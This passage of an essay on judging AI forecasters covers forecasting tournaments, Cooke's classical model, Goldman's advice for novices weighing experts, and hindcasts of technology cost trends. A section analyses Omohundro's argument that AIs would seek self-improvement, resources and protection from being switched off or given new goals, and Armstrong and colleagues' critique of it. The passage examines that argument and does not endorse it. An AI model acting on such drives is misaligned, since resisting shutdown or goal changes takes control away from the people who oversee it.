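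The fox's advantage, Tetlock's best-known finding, didn't show up in the tournament either. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because Tetlock measured calibration among professional experts and the tournament measured the overall accuracy of volunteers. The fox questionnaire was also noisy, which can hide a modest relationship. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest another reason, that people learn which answers make them look good once a measure becomes famous. Foxes may still do better among specialists. But a reader learns almost nothing from a forecaster's claim to be a fox, and would learn more by checking how often the forecaster has changed a published estimate.

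The zero correlation between self-rated expertise and accuracy is more surprising. People differed a lot in how expert they thought they were, and their ratings were very consistent from one set of questions to another. Tests of political knowledge predicted accuracy somewhat better.

### Scores that don't need outcomes

The second-highest entry in the table is a score that can be calculated before the outcomes are known. It measures how close a person's first forecasts are to the crowd's average forecast. This works because the crowd's average is usually more accurate than most of its members, so people who land near it without copying tend to be good forecasters. When later forecasts were included, the score's correlation with accuracy on other questions rose to 0.60.

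Anyone who is right when the crowd is wrong will also do badly on a score of this kind. If the crowd gives an event a 20% chance and a forecaster with better information gives it 70%, she will score poorly until the event happens. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that boldness helped to correct for this. Among people equally close to the crowd, those whose first forecasts were nearer to 0 or 100% tended to be more accurate. For AI timelines, the larger risk is that the whole crowd shares an error, and agreement with the crowd would then measure how fully someone shares that error.

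Himmelstein has since led work on a short test of forecasting skill. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post about that work, the test predicts more than 60% of the variation in how well people forecast elsewhere. That would mean a correlation of at least 0.77, slightly higher than the correlation between two halves of a forecaster's own record. A result that strong is worth checking on a new group of people before anyone uses the test to choose forecasters.

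### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, published another way around the wait in 1991. His method, known as the classical model, gives experts a short record by asking them questions whose answers the organiser already knows. It works as follows:

1. The organiser writes a set of "seed" questions about quantities in the experts' field. The experts must not know the answers or be able to look them up.
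2. For each question, every expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value with an even chance either way, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding.
3. The three numbers create four intervals, and the organiser counts how many true answers fall into each. For a well-calibrated expert, the shares should be close to 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated chances were exactly right would miss these shares by at least as much through bad luck.
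4. The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, compared with a broad range that covers all the experts' answers.
5. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. An expert whose calibration falls below a chosen cutoff gets a weight of zero.
6. The experts answer the questions that the organiser really cares about, and the organiser averages their answers using the weights.

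To calculate calibration, let *s* be the share of true answers in an interval and *p* the share that should be there. The distance between the two sets of shares is

D = Σ s × ln(s / p)

and the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × N × D, where N is the number of seed questions.

Suppose two experts, Carla and Dev, each answer 20 seed questions. The true answers should fall into the four intervals about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. Carla's counts are 1, 8, 10 and 1, so her D is 0.006 and her calibration score is 0.97. Dev is overconfident, and his ranges are so narrow that half the answers fall outside them. His counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, so his D is 0.51 and his calibration score is about 0.00014. Even if his information score is twice hers, her weight is about 3,500 times his, so the panel's answer is almost entirely hers.

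Because the score is a product, experts can't score well just by giving enormous ranges, which can be well calibrated but uninformative, or tiny ranges, which can seem informative but be wrong. Unlike the CWS index, the method also identifies experts who are consistently wrong.

The method assumes that experts who know the limits of their knowledge on seed questions will also know them on the real ones. That is plausible when the seed questions closely resemble the real ones, but questions about last month's benchmark scores would be a poor basis for weighting experts' forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

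Himmelstein and colleagues tried a simplified version of the idea on volunteers. They gave them a 50-item true-or-false quiz on world politics, asked how sure they were of their answers, and compared their confidence with the share they got right. Overconfident volunteers were slightly less accurate forecasters, with a correlation of 0.15. This supports the idea only weakly, but the test left out the method's ranges and information score, and the quiz was not very reliable.

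Their test of weighting is more encouraging. Weights can work well on the questions used to set them and fail on others, so the researchers set the weights using earlier questions and scored the crowd's weighted forecast on 64 later ones. With equal weights, the crowd scored 0.271 on the 0-to-2 scale. Weighting people by past accuracy improved the score to between 0.238 and 0.251, depending on how accuracy was measured. Weights based only on the tests and background information people gave at the start did about as well, at 0.239. Giving better forecasters more weight therefore helps, and an organiser may be able to set the weights before anyone has a track record.

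### How a record can mislead

Unlike the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, people outside tournaments rarely have a record of scored forecasts, and many of their predictions are too vague to score. A commentator who wrote that AI would "soon transform medicine" can claim success after almost any new product. Mellers and colleagues point out that even intelligence analysts often make forecasts without numbers, so they get little feedback.

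A correctly calculated score can still mislead if the questions were easy. If one forecaster gives a 2% chance to each of 50 coups in stable countries and none takes place, her Brier score is 0.0004 on the usual scale from 0 (best) to 1. If a colleague gives his favourite a 60% chance in each of 50 close elections and is right in 30 of them, he scores 0.24. That is about 600 times worse, although his task was much harder and his calibration was perfect. It is fairer to compare forecasters with others who answered the same questions, so researchers subtract the average score on each question from each forecaster's score and divide by the spread of scores.

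Anyone comparing forecasters' scores also has to allow for timing. In the tournament that Himmelstein and colleagues studied, forecasts became steadily more accurate over the last 12 weeks before a question closed. Someone who waits until the final week can look much more skilled than someone who made a forecast three months earlier.

Forecasters who keep their own records can also choose which predictions to report. Suppose someone makes 40 predictions, each with an even chance of coming true, and 20 succeed. An article listing the 15 most impressive successes would contain no false statement, but most readers would think the forecaster was unusually skilled. The Good Judgment Project avoided this problem because IARPA chose the questions and the project scored every forecast. A reader can partly avoid it by finding predictions that the forecaster published together, such as a yearly list,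 and scoring all of them.

Even an honest and complete record may be due to luck if the reader found the forecaster because of it. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, there is about a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. Thousands of people have made public predictions about AI, and those who were right about something dramatic are the ones we hear about. Only their later predictions can show whether they were skilled, just as the early leaders in the tournament had to stay ahead on the next 174 questions.

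### How many questions are enough

Some arithmetic shows how long a record needs to be. Suppose that one forecaster's Brier score is truly 0.02 better than another's on the usual scale, and that the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. The average difference over *n* questions then has a standard error, its typical error from chance, of 0.15 / √n. A common rule is to take a gap seriously when it is at least twice the standard error:

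0.02 = 2 × 0.15 / √n, so √n = 15 and n = 225

Even 225 questions may not be enough, because the observed gap will fall short of 0.02 about half the time by chance. To have an 80% chance of passing the test, we would need about 450 questions. If the true gap were 0.05, 36 questions would be enough to reach two standard errors.

A gap of 0.02 matters, because it is roughly a sixth of the distance between the average Good Judgment volunteer and someone who gave every answer the same probability. But few people have published 225 scorable forecasts about anything, let alone about AI. The project could tell good forecasters from bad ones after 25 questions because it compared the two ends of a large field and averaged over 100 people in each group. If two well-known AI forecasters have a dozen resolved predictions each, a reader usually can't tell from their scores which of them is better.

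The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Ten forecasts about ten benchmarks may all depend on whether one company releases a strong model before December. If it does, a forecaster who expected fast progress will be right on all ten for the same reason, so her record is closer to one result than to ten.

AI systems can also make forecasts, and they can build up a record much faster than people because they can answer thousands of questions in a day. The Brier score works the same way for them, but the questions must close after the system's training data ends, and the system must not have access to later documents. Otherwise, the answers may be in its training data or search results. Asking more questions doesn't guarantee independent results, because one market crash can settle hundreds of financial questions at once. Developers also replace their systems often, so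 by the time a system's three-year forecasts come due, its users may have moved on to a successor with no three-year record of its own.

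## Judging an expert from outside the field

Most people who predict the future of AI in public have no scored record, and few of their readers can check the technical parts of their arguments. Plato described the same difficulty in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson who relies on an expert has to trust blindly. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was less pessimistic. He imagined a novice who must choose between two disagreeing experts and can't become an expert in time, and listed five sources of evidence that could give the novice good reason to believe one of them:

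1. the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people who judge experts, including those who award degrees and licences
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their past records

Goldman thought that past records might be the best of the five, but admitted that a novice can only occasionally find them.

### Watching experts argue

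An expert's argument usually contains some statements that outsiders can check, which Goldman calls exoteric, and many that they can't, which he calls esoteric. If a forecaster says that an AI system doubled its score on a benchmark, anyone can look up the scores. If she adds that the gain reflects better reasoning rather than memory of similar problems, most readers can't tell whether that is true, or how much it would support her conclusion if it were.

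A novice can still learn from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every piece of evidence her opponent offers and he never rebuts hers, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that she knows more. Speed and fluency are weaker signs, because people can practise them. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that an expert's manner is least trustworthy where people pay well for a convincing one, as in court. Public debate about AI has a similar problem, because conference organisers and podcast hosts want guests who talk well.

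Having an answer to everything can also be a bad sign. If a forecaster's theory allows any outcome, she will never lack a reply.

### Ten judges and one source

Ten experts who agree seem more convincing than one, but how much more depends on how they came to agree. Suppose the question is whether AI will reach some milestone by 2035, and a reader starts at 50%. Each expert gets such questions right 60% of the time, whichever answer is true. One expert's "yes" is then 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the true answer is yes as if it is no. If ten experts reach "yes" independently, the reader can multiply the ratios:

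1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, so the odds are 58 to 1 and the probability is about 98%

Now suppose one expert worked out the answer and the other nine repeated it. The nine would have repeated a wrong answer just as readily, so they add no evidence, and the probability stays at 60%. If two more experts work independently and both say no, the odds fall to 1.5 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 0.67, and the probability of yes falls to 40%, even though ten experts said yes and only two said no.

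Goldman makes the general argument with a guru and his followers. Write P(A | B) for the probability of A given B. If experts X and Y both believe a claim, the combined weight of their opinions is

[P(X believes it | it is true) / P(X believes it | it is false)] × [P(Y believes it | X does, and it is true) / P(Y believes it | X does, and it is false)]

The part after the multiplication sign measures what Y adds. A blind follower always agrees with the guru, so both probabilities are 1 and the ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 for a follower who agrees 80% of the time whether the guru is right or wrong. So a little dissent within a group doesn't show that its members think for themselves. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett describes a student in a logic exam who rolls a die before copying his neighbour's answer and writes the opposite if he gets a six, so someone who already knows the neighbour's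 answer learns nothing more from the student's.

Experts can also rely on the same method without having met. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody can misapply. If they all judge a chicken to be male, we should be 90% confident, just as if only one person had looked. Barnett suggests asking whether we could have predicted one expert's opinion from another's before hearing it. If ten AI forecasters fit the same kind of curve to the same benchmark scores, they will get similar dates, and their agreement shows little more than that they did the calculation correctly. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if one had started from benchmark scores, another from spending on research and a third from the history of earlier technologies.

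In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) objected that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption. Coady also gave a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, whose 2013 argument Barnett examines, also defended the value of dependent opinions. She pointed out that sensible people don't copy just anyone. If an expert checks a colleague's reasoning or reliability before agreeing, that agreement is new evidence.

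A small calculation supports her. Suppose a forecaster is right 80% of the time, and a reviewer corrects half of the forecaster's mistakes without spoiling any correct answers. When the two agree, the answer is right with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. If the second person instead worked independently and was also right 80% of the time, their agreement would raise the probability to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. A careful reviewer's agreement is therefore good reason for more confidence in an answer, though not as much as an independent expert's would be.

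Goldman wrote that an expert who hears a colleague's reasons, looks for flaws and finds none adds weight to the colleague's view. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that when we don't know how experts reached their views, we should treat those views as independent until we have evidence that they aren't. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often share influences, even when they haven't influenced one another directly. For AI, it seems safer to assume shared influences, because forecasters read one another's work and rely on much of the same data.

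Near-unanimous agreement among experts still deserves weight. Goldman thought the number of experts on each side might justify trusting one of two rival experts when almost all the others agree with that one, but not when the split is closer. Armstrong and colleagues similarly say a reader can usually dismiss a tiny minority as a fringe, but not either side when both have substantial support.

### Credentials and cognitive islands

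A degree shows that established experts approved of someone's methods and knowledge. Goldman therefore treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts, with the same weakness. If a whole field is mistaken, its teachers will certify students who share the mistake.

Outsiders can judge experts by results they can check themselves. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it would happen, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will know. When astronomers repeatedly get such predictions right, outsiders have good reason to trust them, and some reason to trust the people they train and recommend.

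Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* considers fields that have no such results. He calls a field subtle if outsiders can't recognise success in it. Particle physics is probably subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such link a cognitive island, and his likeliest examples are morality and aesthetics. Only an expert can recognise another expert in these fields, so a complete novice can't tell real experts from false ones.

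People who already know something about the field can do better. If an adviser's arguments keep changing their minds, they can reasonably conclude that the adviser knows more than they do. But they have to judge those arguments themselves, and if their judgement is badly wrong, they will choose bad advisers, who will make them more confident in their mistakes. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and argues that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. Something similar could happen to a reader who already expects human-level AI soon. Forecasters who agree will seem more perceptive, and reading them will make the reader more confident.

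Outsiders can judge skill at building AI, because anyone can see whether a program translates a letter or beats a chess champion. Skill at forecasting distant milestones is harder for them to judge. Nguyen suggests the name "cognitive swamp" for a field whose tests exist but are so obscure or difficult that for a while it works like an island, a field where only experts can recognize other experts, and gives high-end finance before the mortgage crash as a possible case. Long-range AI forecasting fits the description well, because its predictions can be tested, but only once their dates pass. Until then, a professorship in machine learning is much better evidence of skill in machine learning than of skill at forecasting its progress.

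### Who gains from the forecast

An expert's interests are often easier to find out about than their skill. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined economic analyses of new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A gap that large is a reason for readers to find out who paid for an analysis, though it doesn't prove that anyone distorted the results. Companies may have paid mainly for analyses of drugs that they already expected to do well.

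Some AI forecasters have an interest in predicting rapid progress, and others in predicting slow progress. An employee with shares in an AI company gains if investors expect rapid progress. A charity that works on AI risk may raise money more easily if donors think the danger is near. A professor who has spent a career on a rival approach has reason to hope that current methods will stall, and a writer known for scepticism may find it embarrassing to change position. A chief executive may have conflicting interests, wanting investors to expect powerful systems but regulators to think they are far off.

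An interest in the outcome makes an expert's forecast less informative, but not necessarily false. Suppose an executive would publicly predict rapid progress 95% of the time if it were coming, and 80% of the time if it weren't. For a reader who starts at 50%, her prediction of rapid progress raises the probability only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. A prediction of slow progress would lower it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. A forecast that goes against the forecaster's interests therefore deserves much more attention. Some people also join AI companies because they already expect rapid progress, so they may have held that belief before they owned shares.

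A bias is harder to detect when a whole field shares it. Goldman warns that researchers who compete with other fields for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. Asking more researchers from that field won't correct the exaggeration.

### Imagining a different author

Armstrong and colleagues would judge a prediction about AI by someone from outside the field only on its argument. This is hard because of the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone with one good quality has others too. People expect an attractive person to be intelligent, and someone skilled in one field to be skilled in another. Ideally, a reader would assess the prediction without knowing who made it. Failing that, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that someone else did, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, who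 killed people with home-made bombs. If the reader's opinion of the argument changes with the imagined author, the author's reputation is affecting it.

Suppose a Nobel laureate in physics writes that AI will match humans by 2035 because computers will then perform as many operations per second as the brain. If the Unabomber had made the same argument, most readers would soon ask why equal speed should produce equal intelligence, and the physicist needs to answer that question too.

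The check is less useful for readers who can't follow the argument, whoever makes it. They have no reason to believe the claim if the author isn't an expert either. If they believe the claim only when an expert makes it, they aren't necessarily making a mistake, since expertise can be a good reason for trust. But the check shows them that they are relying on the expert's judgement, and they can then ask whether that judgement extends to this kind of prediction.

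### Two forecasters compared

An invented disagreement shows how much the five sources can help an outsider. Erin leads research at an AI company and owns shares in it. She gives a 70% chance that by the end of 2032 AI systems will be able to do any job that people do at a computer. Farid, a professor of cognitive science who has written a sceptical book about current methods, gives the same outcome a 10% chance. Both have made a clear claim with a date, which Armstrong and colleagues count in an expert's favour.

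In a public debate, Erin points to rising test scores. Farid replies that the tests leave out work that takes months and depends on learning from colleagues. She describes a newer test with longer tasks, and he questions whether it resembles a real job. An outsider can confirm the scores, but neither expert has stumped the other.

Forty researchers sign a letter supporting Erin, and twelve support Farid. Most of Erin's supporters work at two companies and rely on the same charts, while half of Farid's took their arguments from his book. The count of 40 to 12 is therefore weak evidence of who is right. Their careers show that Erin can build AI systems and that Farid understands human thinking. Both kinds of knowledge are relevant, but neither career has tested how well they can predict when AI will reach a milestone.

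Erin and Farid also both have a stake in their forecasts, since hers supports the value of her shares and his supports his book. Old interviews might contain a few predictions with dates from each of them, but probably too few to tell skill from luck.

A reader with no other information could reasonably give both forecasts equal weight and estimate about 40%. Armstrong and colleagues think that when experts strongly disagree, it will usually be impossible to identify who is right, partly because judging an expert's qualities is subjective. The reader may learn more by asking what Erin and Farid expect to happen in the next year. If Erin expects an AI system to run a small company's accounts for six months without help, and Farid expects it to fail, an outsider can check the result without understanding either theory.

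## Judging by the model: formulas, hidden assumptions and trends

A reader who can't choose between Erin and Farid can look instead at how they arrived at 70% and 10%. This is easiest when a forecaster has written down a model, which consists of some inputs and a rule for turning them into a prediction. Anyone can then repeat the calculation, change an input they doubt, or run the model on old data to see what it would have predicted, which is impossible with a judgement that exists only in an expert's head. The model's output also doesn't depend on how famous or well-spoken its author is.

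### Formulas against judgement

Psychologists have long compared predictions people make using their own judgment with predictions from formulas. *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) drew on 136 studies and concluded that formulas were almost always at least as accurate. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of studies on human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in more than half they were only slightly better, equally accurate or worse. When the two methods are equally accurate, the formula is still preferable because it is cheaper and anyone can check it.

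A formula can even beat the expert who supplied its criteria. Suppose a psychiatrist predicts relapses from earlier episodes, missed appointments and support at home. These criteria account for four-fifths of the variation in her predictions, and the rest comes from influences unrelated to the patient, such as the psychiatrist's tiredness. A formula that gives the criteria her usual weights leaves out those influences. If its scores correlate at 0.50 with actual relapses, her predictions will correlate at only 0.50 × √0.8, or about 0.45.

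She would do better than the formula if the remaining fifth came from real information. For example, a patient might mention that he has stopped taking his medication, which none of the three criteria covers. People are often good at noticing such things and worse at combining them, so it makes sense for experts to supply the inputs and a formula to combine them.

Experts do badly when asked directly what a new energy technology will cost. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2024), Sievert and colleagues instead asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much each installation needed customising. They then used data on older technologies to turn these ratings into rates of cost reduction. For three technologies with known costs, the projected ranges overlapped 83 to 100% with what happened.

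Armstrong and colleagues suggest that experts who predict badly should design a simple model and use it to make the prediction, citing the review by Grove's team. The evidence supports this only partly for AI. Studies of patients include many cases with known outcomes, so researchers can test which criteria work. An expert who writes a formula for the date of human-level AI will remove their own inconsistency, but has no outcomes to test the criteria against.

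### Finding the missing step

Most arguments about AI are made in prose, where a missing step is easy to overlook. Armstrong and colleagues want readers to find these steps because they show where people really disagree. They found surprisingly little published advice on how to find them, and call the task more an art than a science. In their examples, they mostly look for a known case that fits the argument's premises but not its conclusion, then ask what extra assumption would exclude that case. The person who made the argument may never have thought of that assumption.

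Lucas's argument that a machine can't recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, as humans supposedly can, depends on a hidden assumption. The limit applies to consistent formal systems, but people can still reason while holding inconsistent beliefs, and neither a person nor a real program can instantly prove everything that follows from what it accepts. Lucas was therefore assuming that a program on a real machine behaves more like an idealised logical system than like a person. He may have been right, but whether programs behave that way is a much narrower question than whether AI is possible, and easier to investigate.

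Finding a hidden assumption usually makes a prediction less certain, because the argument no longer supports it in futures where the assumption is false. Once the forecaster adds the assumption as a condition, the prediction applies to fewer futures but is more likely to be true.

### "Could" and "very likely would"

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems of almost any design would develop certain "drives", even if nobody programmed them in. They would try to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources. One of his examples was a superintelligent chess computer whose only goal was to play well. More hardware would help it win, and it would win fewer games if someone switched it off or gave it another goal.

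Armstrong and colleagues split this into a claim that AIs *could* develop such drives and a claim that they *very likely would*. They think Omohundro's paper strongly supports "could". Each step makes the chess computer better at the goal it started with, so the behaviour is consistent with its programming, and only unusual or specially designed goals would safely rule it out. "Very likely would" needs four more assumptions:

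1. Most superintelligent AIs would have different motives from a large share of humans, or else ordinary humans would develop the drives too if they became superintelligent.
2. For an AI, the benefits of becoming harder to exploit outweigh the drawbacks of becoming an expected utility maximiser.
3. Realistic AIs have enough in common for one general claim to hold for almost all of them.
4. Realistic AIs would have the drives so strongly that they would sacrifice anything else to their goals.

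Using humans as possible counterexamples assumes that an AI could have any motive a human can have, as some writers argue. If so, and if nearly every intelligent agent develops the drives, humans should have them. Omohundro cited people's desire to improve themselves as support. But many people turn down high-powered careers, and some avoid becoming more rational, often for religious reasons. Armstrong and colleagues say that if people who want to improve themselves count for the thesis, those who don't should count against it.

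The human cases are weaker evidence than they seem. A person can't rewrite their own brain or run faster on new hardware, so self-improvement is far harder for people than it might be for a program. People also have many goals. A woman who refuses a promotion to spend time with her children is protecting something she values, which is one of Omohundro's drives. Human behaviour is evidence against the idea that intelligence alone makes an agent seek power, but it is little guide to how a much more capable agent with a single simple goal would behave.

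An expected utility maximiser gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Omohundro expected AIs to turn themselves into such agents because other agents can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a drink it prefers. A trader can repeatedly lead it through all three swaps, and it loses three pence each time it returns to the drink it started with.

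Armstrong and colleagues accept that this can happen but doubt that it would push every AI to turn itself into a maximiser. Calculating the expected utility of every action takes too much computing power, so a real AI would get only part of the benefit of doing so. People waste money on extended warranties but rarely keep doing so until they are ruined, and an AI might limit its losses too. It might also worry about permanently losing anything it valued but had failed to include in its utility function. Groups of agents might agree not to become maximisers so that they could get on with one another. The assumption is most plausible where rivals would quickly exploit any weakness.

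Any series of decisions fits some utility function, so calling an AI a utility maximiser predicts nothing until we know more about what it values. This is why the argument needs the assumption that one general claim covers almost all AIs. Simple goals would make such a claim easier to defend, and Armstrong and colleagues think it fairly reasonable to expect them because human morality would be hard to program. They list the strength of the drives separately because an AI could seek resources without harming anyone to get them.

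The argument needs all four assumptions to be true, so someone who gives each an 80% chance, independently of the others, should give the argument only a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of working. The chance that AIs will have the drives could be higher, because they might have them for another reason.

Armstrong and colleagues still value Omohundro's model as a simplification, like supply and demand curves in economics. A designer can use it as a starting point and explain why a particular AI would behave differently. They also observe that critics have often proposed easy ways to dismiss similar warnings about dangerous AI, and that the people who gave the warnings found a flaw in each one. They conclude that nobody should accept a new counterargument before others have examined it. That advice is sensible, but the record would be more convincing if someone other than the people who gave the warnings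 had judged the counterarguments.

### Changing the numbers

If a model contains numbers, its author can run a sensitivity analysis, which means changing some inputs, keeping the rest fixed, and seeing how much the answer changes. *Implications of uncertainty in technology cost projections for least-cost decarbonized electricity systems* is a typical example. It varied only the future costs of different technologies in a model of an electricity system, and kept electricity demand, the discount rate, and the patterns of wind and sunshine the same. The model was simple enough to run hundreds or thousands of times.

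A forecaster could do the same for AI. Suppose she thinks human-level AI will arrive when computers are 1,000 times faster than now, and that their speed doubles every two years. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so her answer is 20 years. She isn't sure of either number, so she tries speedups of 100 to 10,000 times and doubling times of 1.5 to 2.5 years. The answers range from 10 to 33 years. She can fairly say that human-level AI arrives within 35 years in every run.

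But every run of her model assumes that enough computing power will produce human-level AI, so her analysis can't provide any evidence that it will. Armstrong and colleagues therefore describe such methods as a test of a model's robustness more than of its accuracy, and a robust model can be completely wrong.

It helps to change a model's structure as well as its numbers. *The structure of technological learning* does this for the cost of equipment that makes hydrogen from water. A modeller can treat learning as shared across the whole world or as separate for different regions or types of equipment. The researchers found that these choices, all defensible, led to materially different cost forecasts even with the same assumed learning rate. An analyst who varied only the learning rate would have missed this. Analysts still can't test structures they haven't thought of.

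### Testing trends on the past

Non-causal models such as Moore's law contain hardly any argument to evaluate. The best reason to trust such a model is that it would have predicted well in the past, which a hindcast can test. The researcher gives the model only the data up to some past date, has it predict the following years, and compares the predictions with what happened.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics and beer. They assumed that each technology's cost tends to fall by a steady percentage each year, with random shocks along the way. If *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost in year *t*, their basic model is

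y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the average yearly change, called the drift, and n(t) is that year's shock. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. It differs from drawing a straight line through the data because a shock has a lasting effect. If a shortage pushes the cost up by 10%, the model expects later costs to fall from that higher level, while a fitted line would expect the cost to return to the line.

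The researcher forecasts a product's cost by assuming that it will keep changing at its recent average rate, starting from the latest cost. If the cost has fallen from $100 to $60 in five years, the forecast for five years from now is 60% of $60, or $36.

Such a forecast can go wrong because new shocks add up, or because the past few years gave a misleading estimate of the drift. Farmer and Lafond's formula for the expected squared error includes both:

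expected squared error = K² × (m − 1) / (m − 3) × (τ + τ² / m)

Here *m* is the number of past yearly changes used, τ is the number of years ahead, and K is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock. The τ in the last bracket comes from new shocks, and the τ² / m comes from error in estimating the drift. The table gives the square root of the expected squared error, as a multiple of K.

| Years ahead | Using 5 past changes | Using 16 past changes |
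|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

When a forecast extends further into the future than the data cover of the past, misjudging the trend adds more to the error than new shocks do. For someone predicting twenty years ahead from five years of data, the main risk is getting the trend wrong.

For the hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on only five past changes in cost, so that they could make as many forecasts as possible. They forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead, then moved the starting date forward a year and repeated the process, which gave 6,391 forecasts. Errors were larger the further ahead the forecast, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Costs that fell unusually fast one year tended to do so again the next, so the researchers added a number for this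 carry-over, the same for every technology. With that number set to 0.63, the model matched the errors well at almost every forecast distance.

They chose 0.63 because it gave the best match, so the agreement is partly a result of that choice. They point out that one number might easily have failed to fit 20 distances at once. But when they estimated the carry-over directly from the technologies' histories, the average was only about 0.25, which their tests rejected as too low. The higher number may therefore be compensating for another fault in the model.

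The model's forecasts were slightly too optimistic at long range, but the researchers found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. They conclude that sudden changes in a trend happen, but are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Using more historical data improved the forecasts, which suggests that the trends were fairly stable.

For solar panels, the method gives much wider ranges than most readers would expect. Panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and the price had been falling by about 10% a year. The central forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents, with a 95% range of roughly 2 cents to $1.20. Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

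The 6,391 forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), which uses a similar procedure, notes that the errors for a single technology are not independent. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 and one made in 1991 for 2001 cover mostly the same years. Technologies with longer histories also contribute far more forecasts. Farmer and Lafond had 79 years of data on American milk, so milk accounts for about a fifth of their forecasts. They report that giving each technology equal weight made no qualitative difference. However, 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals, plastics or metals, whose costs may have moved together.

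The choice of technologies is a more serious problem. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole period, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop. The hindcasts therefore show only how well trends predict the costs of technologies that turned out to improve. A forecaster who doesn't know whether progress will continue should expect larger errors.

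### Trends against experts

Experts also did badly at forecasting the cost of nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts for the United States were too low by about a factor of three. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) say in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that experts' past technology forecasts were often seriously overconfident, with the true value falling outside the stated range too frequently.

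*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared earlier expert forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts that four trend models made from past dates, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. Some models extended the cost trend over time, as Moore's law does. Others used Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

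The trend models did better. Their 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the models' middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies, which is evidence that the models didn't do better merely by giving wider ranges.

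Six technologies over at most ten years can't show that trend models generally predict better than experts, and Meng and colleagues warn against that conclusion. The technologies all belong to one industry, so many of the same policies and markets affected them. Both methods also underestimated progress in most of the technologies. The researchers think this was probably because government policies and social and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. The trend models included none of these causes, so their forecasts could not account for them.

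Forecasts from experts and from past trends can both be far off, as onshore wind power shows. Berkeley Lab compared actual costs with its 2015 survey of experts. By 2019–20, costs had fallen below even the experts' low estimates, to which they had given a 10% chance. Costs fell by 35 to 46% for each doubling of capacity, two to four times the long-term rate, so extending the old trend would also have overestimated them. When the researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the experts' cost forecasts for 2050 were 50% lower than in 2015, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*.

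Wind costs fell faster than the trend, while Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts had been slightly too optimistic, so a reader can't correct a trend forecast by always adjusting it in the same direction. When there is plenty of past data, it makes sense to start with the trend and its measured errors, then ask experts whether they know of a specific reason for the trend to change. Farmer and Lafond would also use both methods side by side.

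### Too few cases to test

Trends are least helpful for new technologies, which have short histories. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* notes that projections are more uncertain when a technology is at an early stage and past data are limited. CMCC says that experts are often the only source of forecasts for emerging technologies, because nobody has collected the data yet.

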